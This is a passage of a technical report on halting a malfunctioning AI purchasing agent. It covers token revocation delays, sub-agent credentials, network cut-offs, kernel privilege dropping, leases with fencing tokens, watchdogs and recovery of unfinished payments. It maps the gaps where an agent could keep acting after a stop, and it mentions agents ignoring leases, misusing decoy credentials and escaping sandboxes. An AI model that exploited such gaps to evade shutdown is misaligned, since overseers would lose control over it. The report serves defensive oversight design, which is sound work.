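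A successful reply to a revocation request doesn't prove that the token was revoked, because under the standard the issuer sends the same reply when it doesn't recognise the token. If the request contains a mistyped token, the real one stays valid. The company should therefore check that the agent's calls fail after the revocation.

The standard is also designed for cancellation requests from the program that holds the token, but in an emergency the request should come from someone else. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) is a draft standard that would let a security tool send an issuer a request to revoke all of a user's tokens.

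### How long a revoked token keeps working

A revoked token may keep working for a while, depending on how the service checks it. A self-contained token carries its permissions, its expiry time and the issuer's signature. The service can verify the signature quickly without contacting the issuer, but this check doesn't show whether the token has been revoked, so the token works until it expires.

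An opaque token is a meaningless string, so the service has to ask the issuer what the token permits. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, standardised this lookup as RFC 7662. After a token is revoked, the next lookup fails. But a service may save time by caching the answer, or keeping a temporary copy, and a revoked token still works until that copy expires. Richer notes that highly sensitive services can switch off caching.

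At two calls a second and $2,000 a minute, the differences are large.

| How the service checks the token | Longest use after revocation | Calls | Possible spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the issuer at every call | None | 0 | $0 |
| Asks the issuer and caches the answer for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 | $1,000 |
| Checks a self-contained 5-minute token | 5 minutes | 600 | $10,000 |
| Checks a self-contained 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 7,200 | $120,000 |

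These are worst cases, in which the agent renewed its token or the service refreshed its cache just before the stop. On average, about half the token or cache lifetime remains, so an agent with a 60-minute token can make about 3,600 more calls.

The earlier set point of $56,000 allowed one minute for the cut-off. If the agent holds tokens that stay valid for 5 minutes and work without passing through the gate, the cut-off takes up to five minutes and the set point falls to $48,000. With 60-minute tokens, the set point would be minus $62,000. Automating the decision would raise it only to minus $42,000, so no threshold could protect the company.

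Shorter token lifetimes require more frequent renewals, and each renewal depends on the issuer being available. Microsoft experimented with shorter lifetimes and found that they made services less reliable and harder to use without eliminating the risk. The burden may still be acceptable for a purchasing agent. With 40 suppliers, 5-minute tokens require 480 renewals an hour, compared with 7,200 lookups if every service checks every call.

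Another option is to limit how many times the agent can use a credential, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests. A token for 100 calls would last the purchasing agent 50 seconds at its normal speed. If a fault made the agent ten times faster, a 5-minute token would allow 6,000 calls, but the 100-call token would still allow only 100.

### Continuous access evaluation

Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, uses continuous access evaluation to try to avoid this trade-off. When an administrator disables an account, for example, Entra notifies the services that accept its tokens, and they can reject a token that hasn't expired. Microsoft aims for near real time but says that delays of up to 15 minutes are possible, during which the purchasing agent could make 1,800 calls. Because the system no longer relies on expiry, it can also issue tokens that last up to 28 hours instead of one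 hour. If the notification never reached the service, the agent could make 201,600 calls with a 28-hour token.

ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) measured how quickly Microsoft services reject revoked tokens. SharePoint and Teams usually did so within 10 to 40 seconds, but Exchange, the email service, often took up to five minutes. These figures are rough because the security firm took only three measurements for each combination of service and event.

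Coverage was a bigger problem than speed. ERNW found support in only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens it could inspect. It found no sign of support in Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys, so after a stop the company should also replace any secret the agent could have read there. Even where a service supports the system, the program requesting a token has to opt in, and some of Microsoft's own programs regularly didn't. However, only 7 of the 33 services issued the longer-lived tokens, and administrators can shorten those to the normal 60 to 90 minutes with a sign-in setting.

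AI agents often log in as programs rather than as people, and continuous access evaluation covers programs less fully. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* states that for programs the feature applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft's cloud data, and excludes managed identities, which Azure creates so that developers don't have to store passwords.

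In an emergency, an administrator should disable the account rather than remove it from a group that has access. Disabling it triggers a notification, but removing it from the group may take up to a day to take effect.

### Credentials passed to sub-agents

The purchasing agent gives each sub-agent a narrower credential, such as permission to spend up to $5,000 with one supplier. Revoking the agent's own credential should also revoke the sub-agents' credentials.

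If an agent obtains derived tokens from the issuer, the issuer has a record of the whole family and can cancel them together. But some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. This is convenient when agents work across several companies, but the issuer may not know that the copy exists. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation in chains of such copies "largely unsolved".

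One remedy is for each token to refer to its parent, so that a service can check the whole chain before accepting the token. Revoking the purchasing agent's token then blocks every sub-agent below it on its next call. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that the delay from these checks depends on the length of the chain. If each check takes 20 milliseconds, a chain of four adds 80 milliseconds to a call, which would hardly matter for purchasing.

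A simpler rule is that a sub-agent's token must never outlast its parent's. If each agent could issue a fresh 5-minute token just before its own expired, the first sub-agent could continue for nearly 10 minutes, the next for nearly 15, and the chain might never end. Macaroons and Biscuits prevent this because the holder can only add restrictions, so the original expiry time still applies.

The parent can also send a regular heartbeat, and the sub-agents' credentials lapse if the heartbeat stops. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes this existing scheme.

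*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying revocation to the law through an architecture called AULA, in which a registry links every AI agent to a legally responsible person or company. Revoking an agent's authority would invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. Other participating companies' systems would refuse the revoked credentials as soon as they were notified, and a log would record how long the agent took to stop after the legal revocation.

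That delay matters because, under the common law of agency, a manufacturer that has presented the purchasing agent as authorised may still have to honour a deal with a supplier who acted in good faith and hadn't heard of the revocation. Under AULA, a contract could make a revocation count as notice from the time the registry records it. Without such a contract, the manufacturer should notify its suppliers as part of the stop.

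AULA is still a proposal, and its designers list empirical testing as an open question. It allows contracts to require notice periods before a revocation takes effect. That may be reasonable in a commercial dispute, but an emergency stop would need an exemption, because a one-hour notice period would let the purchasing agent spend another $120,000.

A sub-agent sometimes works for more than one parent, for example by negotiating bearing prices for both the purchasing agent and the maintenance department. *VERA* (2026) proposes cancelling only the halted parent's link to the sub-agent, so that the sub-agent can continue its other work. Zhu and Wang add that the sub-agent must not use the other parent's authority to finish the halted parent's orders. In an emergency, it may be safer to halt the shared sub-agent as well until someone has checked which orders belong to which parent.

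An operator can cut off one agent without affecting the others only if each has its own identity, which Microsoft recommends. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents attacked a gateway that offered them a decoy credential. The gateway revoked three agents' access as soon as they used the decoy and refused all 58 of their later requests, while other agents kept their access. In another run, a legitimate agent that had the correct key used the decoy anyway and also lost its access.

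Unauthorized parties can also obtain tokens. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes tying each token to a key in the secure hardware of the agent's machine, so that a copied token would not work on any other. The issuer could destroy the key by revoking the token.

### Isolating the network

A network block can stop an agent from using even credentials that nobody knows about. The usual design is default-deny, in which the firewall blocks all outgoing connections except those on a short list. During normal operation, the purchasing agent's servers can reach the gate and little else. During a stop, the company removes the gate from the list too.

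Adding a firewall rule to block an agent's traffic may not close connections that are already open. Many firewalls check their rules when a connection begins and then let its traffic through until it ends. An agent that keeps one connection open for hours could continue to send requests after the rule changes. The operator also has to clear the firewall's record of open connections or close the connections at the proxy.

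Network rules can also limit where tokens work. In every measurement ERNW made, services that accepted tokens only from approved network addresses immediately rejected requests from elsewhere. Where services support this, the company could restrict the agent's tokens to the gate's address. It should add the rule before an emergency, because Microsoft says that policy changes may take up to a day to take effect.

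The network block must still let through traffic from the program that cancels orders, as well as the logs that investigators will need. That program, like the fallback program, needs its own supplier logins.

### Freezing, killing and cutting power

Killing a process ends it and discards its memory, while freezing suspends it with its memory intact, so investigators can see what the agent was doing and which sub-agents it had started. But like a paused agent, a frozen process still has its credentials. A 60-minute token will have expired after an hour, but a permanent key from a supplier will still work.

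A killed process may also restart automatically. Companies often run software under a supervisor program that restarts anything that crashes, and the supervisor may treat a deliberate kill as a crash. Someone has to turn off automatic restarts before killing the process.

If the agent runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others), the operator can save a snapshot of the machine and then shut it down. This preserves the evidence and leaves nothing that can resume by itself. But restoring the snapshot also restores its credentials and scheduled jobs, so the company should revoke the credentials first.

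Cutting power stops a server no matter what its software is doing. It also erases the contents of memory, can damage files and stops other users' programs on the same machine. Many servers restart when the power returns. A company that rents its servers usually can't cut their power, but it can force a virtual machine off through the cloud provider, which has much the same effect on the agent. Cutting off a whole data centre, or making chips stop working without a valid licence, is a much larger undertaking.

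### An order for the cuts

For the purchasing agent, a sensible order would be:

1. Set the gate to refuse every request from the agent and its sub-agents.
2. Turn off the scheduler, the queue workers, automatic restarts and the issuing of new tokens.
3. Revoke existing credentials, beginning with payments.
4. Block the network and close open connections.
5. Freeze the remaining processes, save their memory and then kill them.
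6. Cut power if the agent is still active.

The gate comes first because it takes effect on the next call and covers almost everything. The company has to stop issuing new tokens before it revokes the old ones, because otherwise the agent could replace them. It cuts off payments before other credentials because it may never recover the money. It kills the processes late because their memory may hold the only list of sub-agents, and it cuts power last because that does the most damage to other work.

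A program should start several of these steps at once if it can. The order matters most when a person has to do them by hand, or when one step could interfere with another. For instance, blocking the network too early might prevent the stopping program from sending its requests to revoke credentials.

If the company has no gate, it should cut off network access first. A revoked self-contained token can keep working for an hour, whereas blocking the network and closing open connections may take seconds.

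Zhu and Wang's tests support using more than one measure to stop an agent. An action the agent had already scheduled still went through when they only cancelled a task or only prevented the agent from gaining new authority. The service that would carry out the action refused it when they also placed a barrier there. The tests were small and did not involve real providers.

### Products available in 2026

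The main products cut access at different points. In November, CrowdStrike introduced an "AI Kill Switch", which it says gives quick control over access to AI models. Cutting off model access alone leaves the orchestrator running.

Microsoft's Entra lets an administrator disable the identity of one agent, of all the agents built from the same template (a "blueprint"), or of every agent in the company. A disabled agent can't get new tokens, but the ones it already has may still work. Microsoft recommends running the company-wide block in report-only mode first, which records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The company should do this well before an emergency, so that when one happens it only has to switch the block on.

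Disabling a blueprint is more suitable for an emergency than deleting it. Microsoft says that hours or days may pass after a blueprint is deleted before the system removes the individual agents' identities. Disabling also keeps the records that investigators will want.

NVIDIA's safety platform for agents isolates the environment they run in. Blycha and colleagues report NVIDIA's claim that separate hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary. Restarting the agent's sandbox also gives it new credentials and invalidates the old ones.

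CrowdStrike says that none of the agents it uses for simulated attacks has escaped its sandboxes. That is encouraging, but like NVIDIA's figure, it is a vendor's claim about its own product.

### When the owner doesn't take part

Each of these cuts depends on whoever controls the resource. ERNW notes that companies outside Microsoft have no public way to add continuous access evaluation to their own services, so the manufacturer can't count on its suppliers to receive notifications from Entra. If the agent holds a supplier's key directly and the supplier takes two hours to cancel it, the agent could spend $240,000 in that time.

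Sometimes the company can't tell whether a cut has worked. Zhu and Wang's system therefore reports that the agent's old authority is gone, that some of it remains, or that the evidence is insufficient. If a service can't answer queries about its pending work, refuse old requests or confirm that they have ended, the evidence remains insufficient however long the operator waits. A control panel that showed "halted" after a timeout could therefore be wrong.

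Copies of the agent are even harder to cut off. AULA's revocation wouldn't reach a copy made outside the registered chain, because the copy has no derived credential to cancel. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their design prevents someone from copying a model with publicly available weights to hardware outside the system. Participating companies could refuse to deal with the copy, but it could still use that hardware and any service that accepts unregistered agents.

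For ordinary resources, the manufacturer can avoid much of this problem by agreeing in advance with each owner how quickly the owner will act, even at night. If a supplier can't cancel a login quickly enough, the agent should use that supplier only through the custodian.

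## How a system gives up its own access

In self-isolation, the system, or trusted code running beside it, drops the system's access without waiting for an outside command. All the cuts described so far start with such a command, which may never arrive. The link to the operators may be down, or the monitor that should raise the alarm may have crashed. A network split may also leave the agent in contact with its suppliers but not with anyone who could stop it.

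### Dropping privileges for good

A program can normally do anything its user account can do. Several operating systems let a program permanently give up abilities it doesn't need, so that it can do less damage if it later malfunctions or an attacker takes it over.

On the operating system OpenBSD, a program can give up access by calling a function named pledge. OpenBSD's *PLEDGE(2)* divides the operations a program can request from the system into about three dozen groups, and the program lists the groups it will still need. With some exceptions, the system kills the program if it later tries an operation outside the list. The program can call pledge again to remove groups from the list, but it cannot add any.

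*Capsicum*, by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, describes a different approach, designed for the operating system FreeBSD. A program that enters "capability mode" can no longer reach anything by a system-wide name, such as a file path or a network address. It can use only the files and connections it already holds, and each of these can have its own limits, such as read-only access. Any program it starts afterwards has the same restriction.

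Linux has a feature called seccomp that filters system calls. These are the requests a program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or send data. Kerrisk's *System Programming for Linux Containers* (2023) explains that a process installs a filter for itself, the kernel then applies it to every system call, and the process can't remove it. The Linux kernel's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* adds that child processes get the same filter. Before installing a filter, an ordinary process must set a flag that stops it from gaining new privileges by starting a more powerful program. According to the Linux kernel documentation, nothing can unset that flag.

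In all three systems, the process can't take back the privileges it gave up, because the kernel keeps the record of them and offers no way to restore them. Malicious code that later takes over the process is under the same restriction, unless it exploits a bug in the kernel.

A process can drop only its own privileges, though. An operator can't install a seccomp filter on an orchestrator that is already running, so in an emergency the orchestrator would have to install it, and the orchestrator may be the part that is malfunctioning. Privilege dropping therefore works best in advance. A small trusted launcher can give up every privilege the purchasing agent will never need and then start the orchestrator, which inherits the restrictions.

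### What survives the drop

After a system gives up access, files and connections it already has open may keep working. OpenBSD's *pledge* separates reading and writing through open files and connections from opening files or using the network. An orchestrator that gives up networking but keeps ordinary reading and writing can therefore still send orders through a connection it opened earlier.

FreeBSD's *cap_enter* manual page warns that a process entering capability mode also keeps its memory contents, which could include a payment key. The page recommends starting a fresh program inside the sandbox with as few inherited rights as possible.

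When one thread in a Linux process installs a new filter, the filter doesn't automatically cover the process's other running threads. The man-pages' *seccomp(2)* describes an option that applies it to all of them.

Helper processes are probably the easiest to forget. If the orchestrator starts a payment helper before giving up its own network access, the helper keeps its access, and the orchestrator can still send it payment requests through an open channel. It is safer to stop the helpers, close the connections and erase the keys before dropping privileges.

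Dropping privileges also affects only one running program. A new copy of the orchestrator starts with whatever access its launcher allows.

### Leases

With a lease, nobody has to act at the moment of the stop. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time.

Leases were designed to keep copies of files consistent across a network. A workstation that keeps a copy of a file gets a lease on it, and the file server blocks changes to the file during the lease unless the workstation approves them. If the workstation crashes or the network fails, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change. The server doesn't need to contact the workstation, because each can use its own clock to tell when the lease ends.

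The purchasing agent's one-minute payment lease works the same way. The supervisor stops the agent by not renewing the lease, and a network failure also stops it.

Short leases can add little load to a server. In Gray and Cheriton's model of a file system, a 10-second lease kept the server's load within 5% of what it would be if leases never expired.

### The last safe moment to start an action

An agent with a 60-second lease must stop taking new actions before its clock shows 60 seconds, because an action that starts at 59 seconds may finish after the lease has ended, and the clock may be slow.

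Let *D* be the length of the lease, *a* the longest that an action can take, and *s* the fraction by which the holder's clock may run slow. The last action must start by *D* − *a* in real time. During that period, a slow clock may advance by only (1 − *s*)(*D* − *a*), so the latest safe start on the holder's clock is

*h* = (1 − *s*)(*D* − *a*).

With a 60-second lease, actions of up to 5 seconds and a clock that may run 1% slow,

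*h* = 0.99 × (60 − 5) = 54.45 seconds.

The agent must start its last action by 54.4 seconds (rounded down) on its own clock. If it went only by the 60-second limit, it could start a payment when its clock read 59.9 seconds, though 60.5 seconds had really passed, and finish it at 65.5 seconds.

The holder should count from the moment it asked for the lease. The supervisor can't have granted the lease before then, so the holder's count can't start too late. If it counted from the moment the reply arrived, and replies could take 2 seconds, it would have to stop at 52.4 seconds instead. Gray and Cheriton's formula makes a similar correction. The time the holder can use is

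*t*<sub>c</sub> = max(0, *t*<sub>s</sub> − (*m*<sub>prop</sub> + 2*m*<sub>proc</sub>) − ε),

where *t*<sub>s</sub> is the lease length at the server, *m*<sub>prop</sub> is the time a message spends travelling, *m*<sub>proc</sub> is the time each end takes to process it, and ε is an allowance for clock error.

A clock error is dangerous if the holder's clock is slow or the server's is fast, because the holder may keep acting after the lease has expired on the server. The opposite errors only make the holder stop early and require some extra renewals.

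A 1% allowance is 500 times the drift of an ordinary quartz clock, which Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, gives as 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day. A bigger danger is that an automatic correction could set the clock back by several seconds. The holder should therefore use a timer that only counts forward and ignores changes to the clock.

The lease also has to be much longer than the actions. With a 10-second lease and 5-second actions, the agent would have to stop starting new actions after 4.9 seconds.

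### When a paused program wakes up

This calculation assumes that the program keeps running, but computers sometimes freeze programs without warning. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, shows how this defeats a lease. For the purchasing agent, it could happen like this:

1. The agent checks its lease at 50 seconds, finds it valid and prepares a payment.
2. Before it sends the payment, its server freezes for two minutes.
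3. The lease expires, and the fallback program takes over the purchasing.
4. The server unfreezes, and the agent sends the payment.

Checking the lease again just before sending doesn't solve this, because the program can freeze between the check and the payment. Kleppmann notes that the database HBase used to have this bug, and that some programs have paused for several minutes while the system freed unused memory. The network can also delay messages. In one incident at the software-hosting company GitHub, it delayed data by about 90 seconds, so a request sent during a valid 60-second lease could have arrived after the lease ended.

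Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time the lease service grants a lease to a new holder. Every request carries its sender's number, and the resource rejects any request with a number lower than the highest it has processed. If the agent holds lease 33 and the fallback program gets lease 34, the payment service rejects the agent's late payment once it has processed a request numbered 34. This works even if the agent hasn't detected that its lease has expired.

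This works for handing a job from one program to another, but after an emergency stop there may be no program to take over. If nobody sends a request numbered 34, nothing makes the payment service refuse number 33. The stop therefore has to raise the minimum number that the payment service accepts. If a network failure prevents that, the service needs to have lease 33's expiry time and check it against its own clock.

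The resource also has to support the check. Developers can try this with a demonstration from etcd, a database that many server clusters use for coordination. In the demonstration, the storage program rejects requests from a client whose lease has expired. But most suppliers' websites don't check fencing tokens, so the manufacturer would have to check them at its own gate. A payment delayed between the gate and the bank would still go through.

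Kleppmann's article criticizes Redlock, a locking method for the database Redis. According to *The Redlock Algorithm*, Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, defended the method as safe enough in practice, and it subtracts 1–2% from each lease to allow for clock drift. Both men agree that fencing tokens give stronger guarantees where the resource supports them. Those guarantees are worth having for irreversible payments.

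### Servers that stop themselves

Operators of server clusters have used self-isolation for many years. A cluster is a group of servers that can take over each other's work. If the network splits, each side may register the other as failed, and both may then write to the same data and corrupt it.

The usual remedy is to let a group of servers continue only if it contains a majority, since two separate groups can't both have one. A server that loses contact with the majority "fences" itself, which means it cuts itself off from the shared work. SUSE's *Configuring Diskless SBD in an Existing High Availability Cluster* describes SBD, a program that fences a server when the server loses contact with the majority, when a program SBD monitors fails permanently, or when the cluster's manager requires the server's removal.

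In an example from SUSE, server A can't reach servers B and C, which can still reach each other. If A also can't reach most of the shared disks that the servers use for fencing, it shuts itself off, and B and C continue without having to get a message to A.

SBD, the program that shuts the server off, may get stuck, so a hardware watchdog backs it up. If SBD stops sending its regular signals to the watchdog, the watchdog restarts the server. According to Debian's *SBD(8)*, this works even in clusters with no shared disks.

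ClusterLabs, which develops cluster software, advises against relying on a software watchdog, which depends on a working operating system. A fault that freezes the whole server would freeze the watchdog too.

The purchasing agent's servers could use the same arrangement. A small supervisor on each server would signal the watchdog only while the agent's lease was valid or the agent was safely halted. But a watchdog only restarts the machine, so the company would still need the stored halt state to keep the agent stopped after the restart.

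### The dead man's switch

Trains have a dead man's switch that, like a lease, stops the system when the signal to continue ends. The driver has to keep pressing a handle or pedal, and the brakes come on when the driver lets go.

The weight of an unconscious driver can hold down a dead man's pedal, so many trains also have a vigilance device, which requires the driver to respond every so often. The manufacturer could do something similar by occasionally sending its fraud monitor a fake suspicious payment. If the monitor doesn't flag it, the supervisor stops renewing the agent's lease. A monitor that is running but no longer checking anything would fail this test.

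A train's dead man's switch checks the driver, who is in charge, rather than the engine. An agent's lease should likewise depend on whether the people and programs overseeing the agent are still working. The agent's report that it is healthy is much weaker evidence. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for tracking agents, warns that a failed agent can't be relied on to announce its failure. A server therefore marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 missed heartbeat intervals, which allows for one lost heartbeat and some network delay. This status is useful as an alarm, but it doesn't latch, because the agent returns to normal status as soon as it sends anything.

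The word "heartbeat" can also mean nearly the opposite. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) describes the heartbeat in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, as a timer that wakes the agent to work by itself, every 30 minutes by default. An operator who wants to stop an OpenClaw agent has to turn off the heartbeat, but doing so doesn't revoke any of the agent's access.

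### Agent runtimes with leases and heartbeats

Some recent agent systems combine these methods. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) describes Enclawed, a system for running AI agents on supercomputers. Several coordinator programs vote on who may act, and they grant a lease only in reply to a fresh heartbeat. A key in a separate hardware device signs each heartbeat.

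A supervisor outside each agent checks the lease every tenth of a second. If the lease has lapsed, the supervisor pauses the agent and everything the agent has started. If the hardware device reports tampering, the supervisor kills them all. The supervisor counts each lease from the time it sent the heartbeat and subtracts a margin, so the agent always loses its permission before the coordinators treat the lease as expired.

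Metere tested this with 16 agents on 10-second leases. After Metere shut down two of the four coordinators, the other two no longer had enough votes to renew any leases, and all 16 agents paused 7.8 to 7.9 seconds later. None of them sent a request to the AI model during the 10.2 seconds when all were paused. They resumed about two seconds after the coordinators came back. Everything ran on one computer, so the test is weak evidence of how the system would behave on a real network, but it shows that losing the coordinators stops the agents without a command.

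An earlier version of Enclawed paused the agents but not the simulations they had started, because those ran in a separate session. Metere found this instance of the helper-process problem only by running real agents.

When a lease lapses in Enclawed, the agents pause but resume automatically, so the halt is not latched. The coordinators can also evict an agent, and an evicted identity can never rejoin.

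Deochake's system protects the services that agents use. A parent agent signs a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and its sub-agents attach the latest one to each request. Services refuse requests whose heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old. If the parent stops, its sub-agents lose access within

30 + 10 + ε seconds,

where the 10 allows for the interval between heartbeats and ε is the clock error. In a test, the last access came after 39.2 seconds. At the purchasing agent's rates, 40 seconds allows 80 calls and about $1,333 of spending.

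Deochake also tried this with five AI workers, using shorter intervals that gave a limit of 20 seconds. After the parent stopped, the workers made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then no more. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour. The workers don't have to cooperate, because the services do the checking.

A heartbeat from the parent proves only that the parent is running. A faulty parent will keep its sub-agents going until someone stops it, and Deochake's system relies on a separate monitor to detect the fault. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can produce valid heartbeats until the services receive an update that makes them reject that key.

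Other designs from 2026 use parts of the same approach:

- *HearthNet* (2026), a system of smart-home agents, marks an agent as unresponsive after two missed heartbeats. If a restarted agent sends a command based on old information or an expired lease, the main agent rejects it, much as a fencing check would.
- *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives every permission an expiry time. An agent that needs access for weeks gets it through repeated short renewals, each of which leaves a record.
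- *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends time limits on sub-agents so that they shut down by themselves if they lose their parent.

In the NVIDIA runtime that Blycha and colleagues describe, deleting an agent's sandbox also cuts off the supervisor, so a frozen agent can't resume. The agent stays stopped by default, which is the right default for an emergency.

### False stops during outages

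Like the stop button's circuit, self-isolation fails safe at the price of false trips, because outages stop healthy agents too.

Occasional lost heartbeats do little harm. In Deochake's simulation, with heartbeats every 10 seconds and a 30-second limit, losing 10% of heartbeats caused services to refuse only 0.15% of legitimate requests. But a complete 40-second outage would freeze every sub-agent, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. A second delivery route helps if it doesn't fail along with the first.

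A parent can also hand out heartbeats in advance. If these heartbeats cover the next 30 seconds, the sub-agents can work through a short outage, but they can also keep working longer after a real stop.

Longer leases involve the same trade-off. If the purchasing agent tries to renew its 60-second lease every 10 seconds, an outage of less than 40 seconds won't stop it, because at least one attempt will succeed before the 54.4-second limit. With a three-minute lease, the agent could keep running through an outage of up to 2 minutes 40 seconds. But if the company relies on the lease to cut off access, doing so could take three minutes instead of one, and the set point would fall from $56,000 to $52,000. That is a small loss if the longer lease prevents frequent false stops.

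Using several supervisors makes false stops less likely, provided there are enough of them. In Metere's system, a swarm with two or three coordinators stops if any one of them fails. Four coordinators can tolerate one failure, and seven can tolerate two. Maintenance can also cause false stops. According to an older Debian manual, when a cluster has lost most of its fencing disks, shutting down so many servers that the rest are no longer a majority makes all the remaining servers shut themselves off.

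The company also has to decide whether a person must release the agent after every lapse. An emergency stop should latch, but if brief outages happen every week, staff may start releasing the agent without checking anything. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent resume automatically after a short outage if the supervisor is still working, no stop condition has been met and nobody has ordered a stop. After a longer outage, or if the supervisor itself failed, a person should check before the agent resumes. The stop latches because the supervisor refuses to renew the lease once its stored record is marked "halted".

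Where stopping is dangerous, as with a drug pump or an aircraft, control should pass to the fallback controller when the system loses its lease. That controller can't depend on the same lease, or one outage would disable both.

### What must sit outside the model

Self-isolation is unreliable if the faulty component has to carry it out. A confused agent may misread its lease, and an agent with a reason to keep working may ignore it. Writing "stop if you lose contact" in the model's instructions doesn't solve this, because the model still has to interpret them. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* makes this point about OpenClaw, which adds a text file of behavioural rules to every prompt. The paper recommends an enforcement point in ordinary code instead.

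For the purchasing agent, the parts could sit as follows.

| Part | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to renew the lease | A supervisor on another server | A faulty agent can't extend its own permission |
| The check that the lease is valid | The gate, using its own clock | It works even if the agent is paused or has the wrong time |
| The check of the fencing token | The gate or the payment service | A late request may come from an agent that has already lost its lease |
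| Limits on files and programs | The operating system's kernel | The orchestrator can't remove them |
| The watchdog | Separate hardware | It works even if the operating system freezes |
| Saving notes and finishing the current step | The agent may do this | The stop doesn't depend on it |

The supervisor's signing key also has to be out of the agent's reach, since an agent with the key could renew its own lease. Metere and Deochake both recommend keeping such keys in secure hardware.

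The model can still help by asking for a halt. If the purchasing agent notices that it has paid a fraudster, it should be able to make this request, and the supervisor should grant it immediately. If the request turns out to be a false alarm, some work is lost. But the supervisor should ignore any request from the agent to keep its access during a stop.

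## Unfinished work and restarting after a stop

An agent that works around the clock always has unfinished work when a stop fires. The average number of jobs in progress is the rate at which they start multiplied by the average time each one takes. The purchasing agent makes two calls a second, so if suppliers take 1.5 seconds to answer, about three calls are unanswered at any moment. If it places two orders a minute and each takes ten minutes from the first request to a booked delivery, about 20 orders are in progress. The unfinished work also includes unread messages in the inbox and repeat orders scheduled for later.

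The stop holds the messages and repeat orders, so they can wait. The unanswered calls and half-finished orders involve other companies, which keep working while the agent is halted.

### Requests without an answer

Suppose the agent sends a request to pay $4,000 and the stop cuts its connection before a reply arrives. The request may have been lost on the way. The payment service may have received it and crashed partway through, or made the payment and lost only the reply. The request may also still be in transit and take effect a minute from now. The company gets no reply in any of these cases, so it can't tell them apart.

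If the company assumes the payment failed and sends it again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment worked, the supplier may never ship the goods. Further messages can't completely remove the doubt, because they can get lost too. Even if the service truthfully answers that it has no such payment, the original request may still arrive later. The company has to wait out the longest plausible delay or get the service to refuse the payment if it arrives late.

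### Write-ahead logs

The company first needs to know which requests are in doubt. A program with a write-ahead log saves a record of each action to disk before carrying it out, and adds the result afterwards. Databases have long used such logs to recover from crashes. After a stop, any action recorded without a result is in doubt, and an action with no record never started. Of the 7,200 calls in the agent's last hour, only about three would be in doubt, few enough for people to check by hand.

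The record of an action has to come before the action. If the program sent a payment and then wrote the record, a stop between the two would leave a payment that nobody knew to look for. The gate should keep this log, because a faulty orchestrator might skip entries.

The log can't show whether a payment in doubt went through. For that, the company has to ask the payment service.

### Making a repeat harmless

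An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a reorder level to 400 is idempotent, but paying $4,000 isn't. An idempotency key, a unique value attached to the request, fixes this by letting the receiver recognise a repeat. *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, from the payment company Stripe, covers the case in which a charge succeeds but the client never gets the answer. When the client repeats the request with the same key, the server returns the saved result instead of charging the customer again.

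According to Stripe's documentation, the server saves the first result for each key whether the request succeeded or failed. Repeating a request that caused a server error therefore returns the same error. To try again, the company needs a new key, but it should first check that the failed attempt moved no money.

An agent that makes up a new key for every attempt gets no protection against duplicate payments. A language model that restarts and reconstructs an order from its notes could easily do this, so the orchestrator should derive the key from the order number and save it in the log before the first attempt. Some payment services delete keys after 24 hours by default and then treat a repeated request as a new payment, so a retry on Monday after a stop on Friday could pay twice.

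Repeating a request is also a bad way to find out what happened to it. If the first payment request never arrived, repeating it will make the payment, perhaps to a fraudster. Staff should instead look up the payment while the agent is halted.

*Idempotency keys*, a guide for developers, notes that requests are harder to design when they also have to change an outside system, such as when an app charges a card before handing over the goods. The company can undo changes only in its own database.

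### Two-phase commit and the missing coordinator

An order changes records at the supplier, the bank and the delivery firm. Two-phase commit is a method for making such changes either everywhere or nowhere. One program acts as the coordinator:

1. The coordinator asks every participant to prepare.
2. Each participant checks that it can make its change. If so, it saves the change to disk, locks the records involved and votes yes. Otherwise it votes no.
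3. If everyone votes yes, the coordinator logs a decision to commit. If anyone votes no, it logs a decision to abort.
4. It tells the participants, and they carry out the decision and release their locks.

A participant that has voted yes has to keep its records locked until it learns the decision. It can't back out, because the coordinator may already have told the others to commit, and it can't commit, because another participant may have voted no.

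Suppose the purchasing agent's orchestrator is the coordinator, and the stop kills it just after the supplier and the bank vote yes. The supplier keeps 500 bearings locked and the bank keeps $4,000 locked. The locks might last a minute after a crash, but an emergency stop deliberately keeps the orchestrator off, perhaps for days, and nobody else can buy the bearings during that time.

The company can avoid this by running the coordinator on a separate server that the stop doesn't shut down. The coordinator then checks its log and commits if it finds a decision to commit, or aborts if it doesn't. The supplier could also force a decision manually, but if it releases its hold on the bearings and the bank then pays, the manufacturer will have paid for bearings it doesn't get. Most suppliers would probably refuse two-phase commit anyway, because a customer's breakdown could lock up their stock.

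### Sagas

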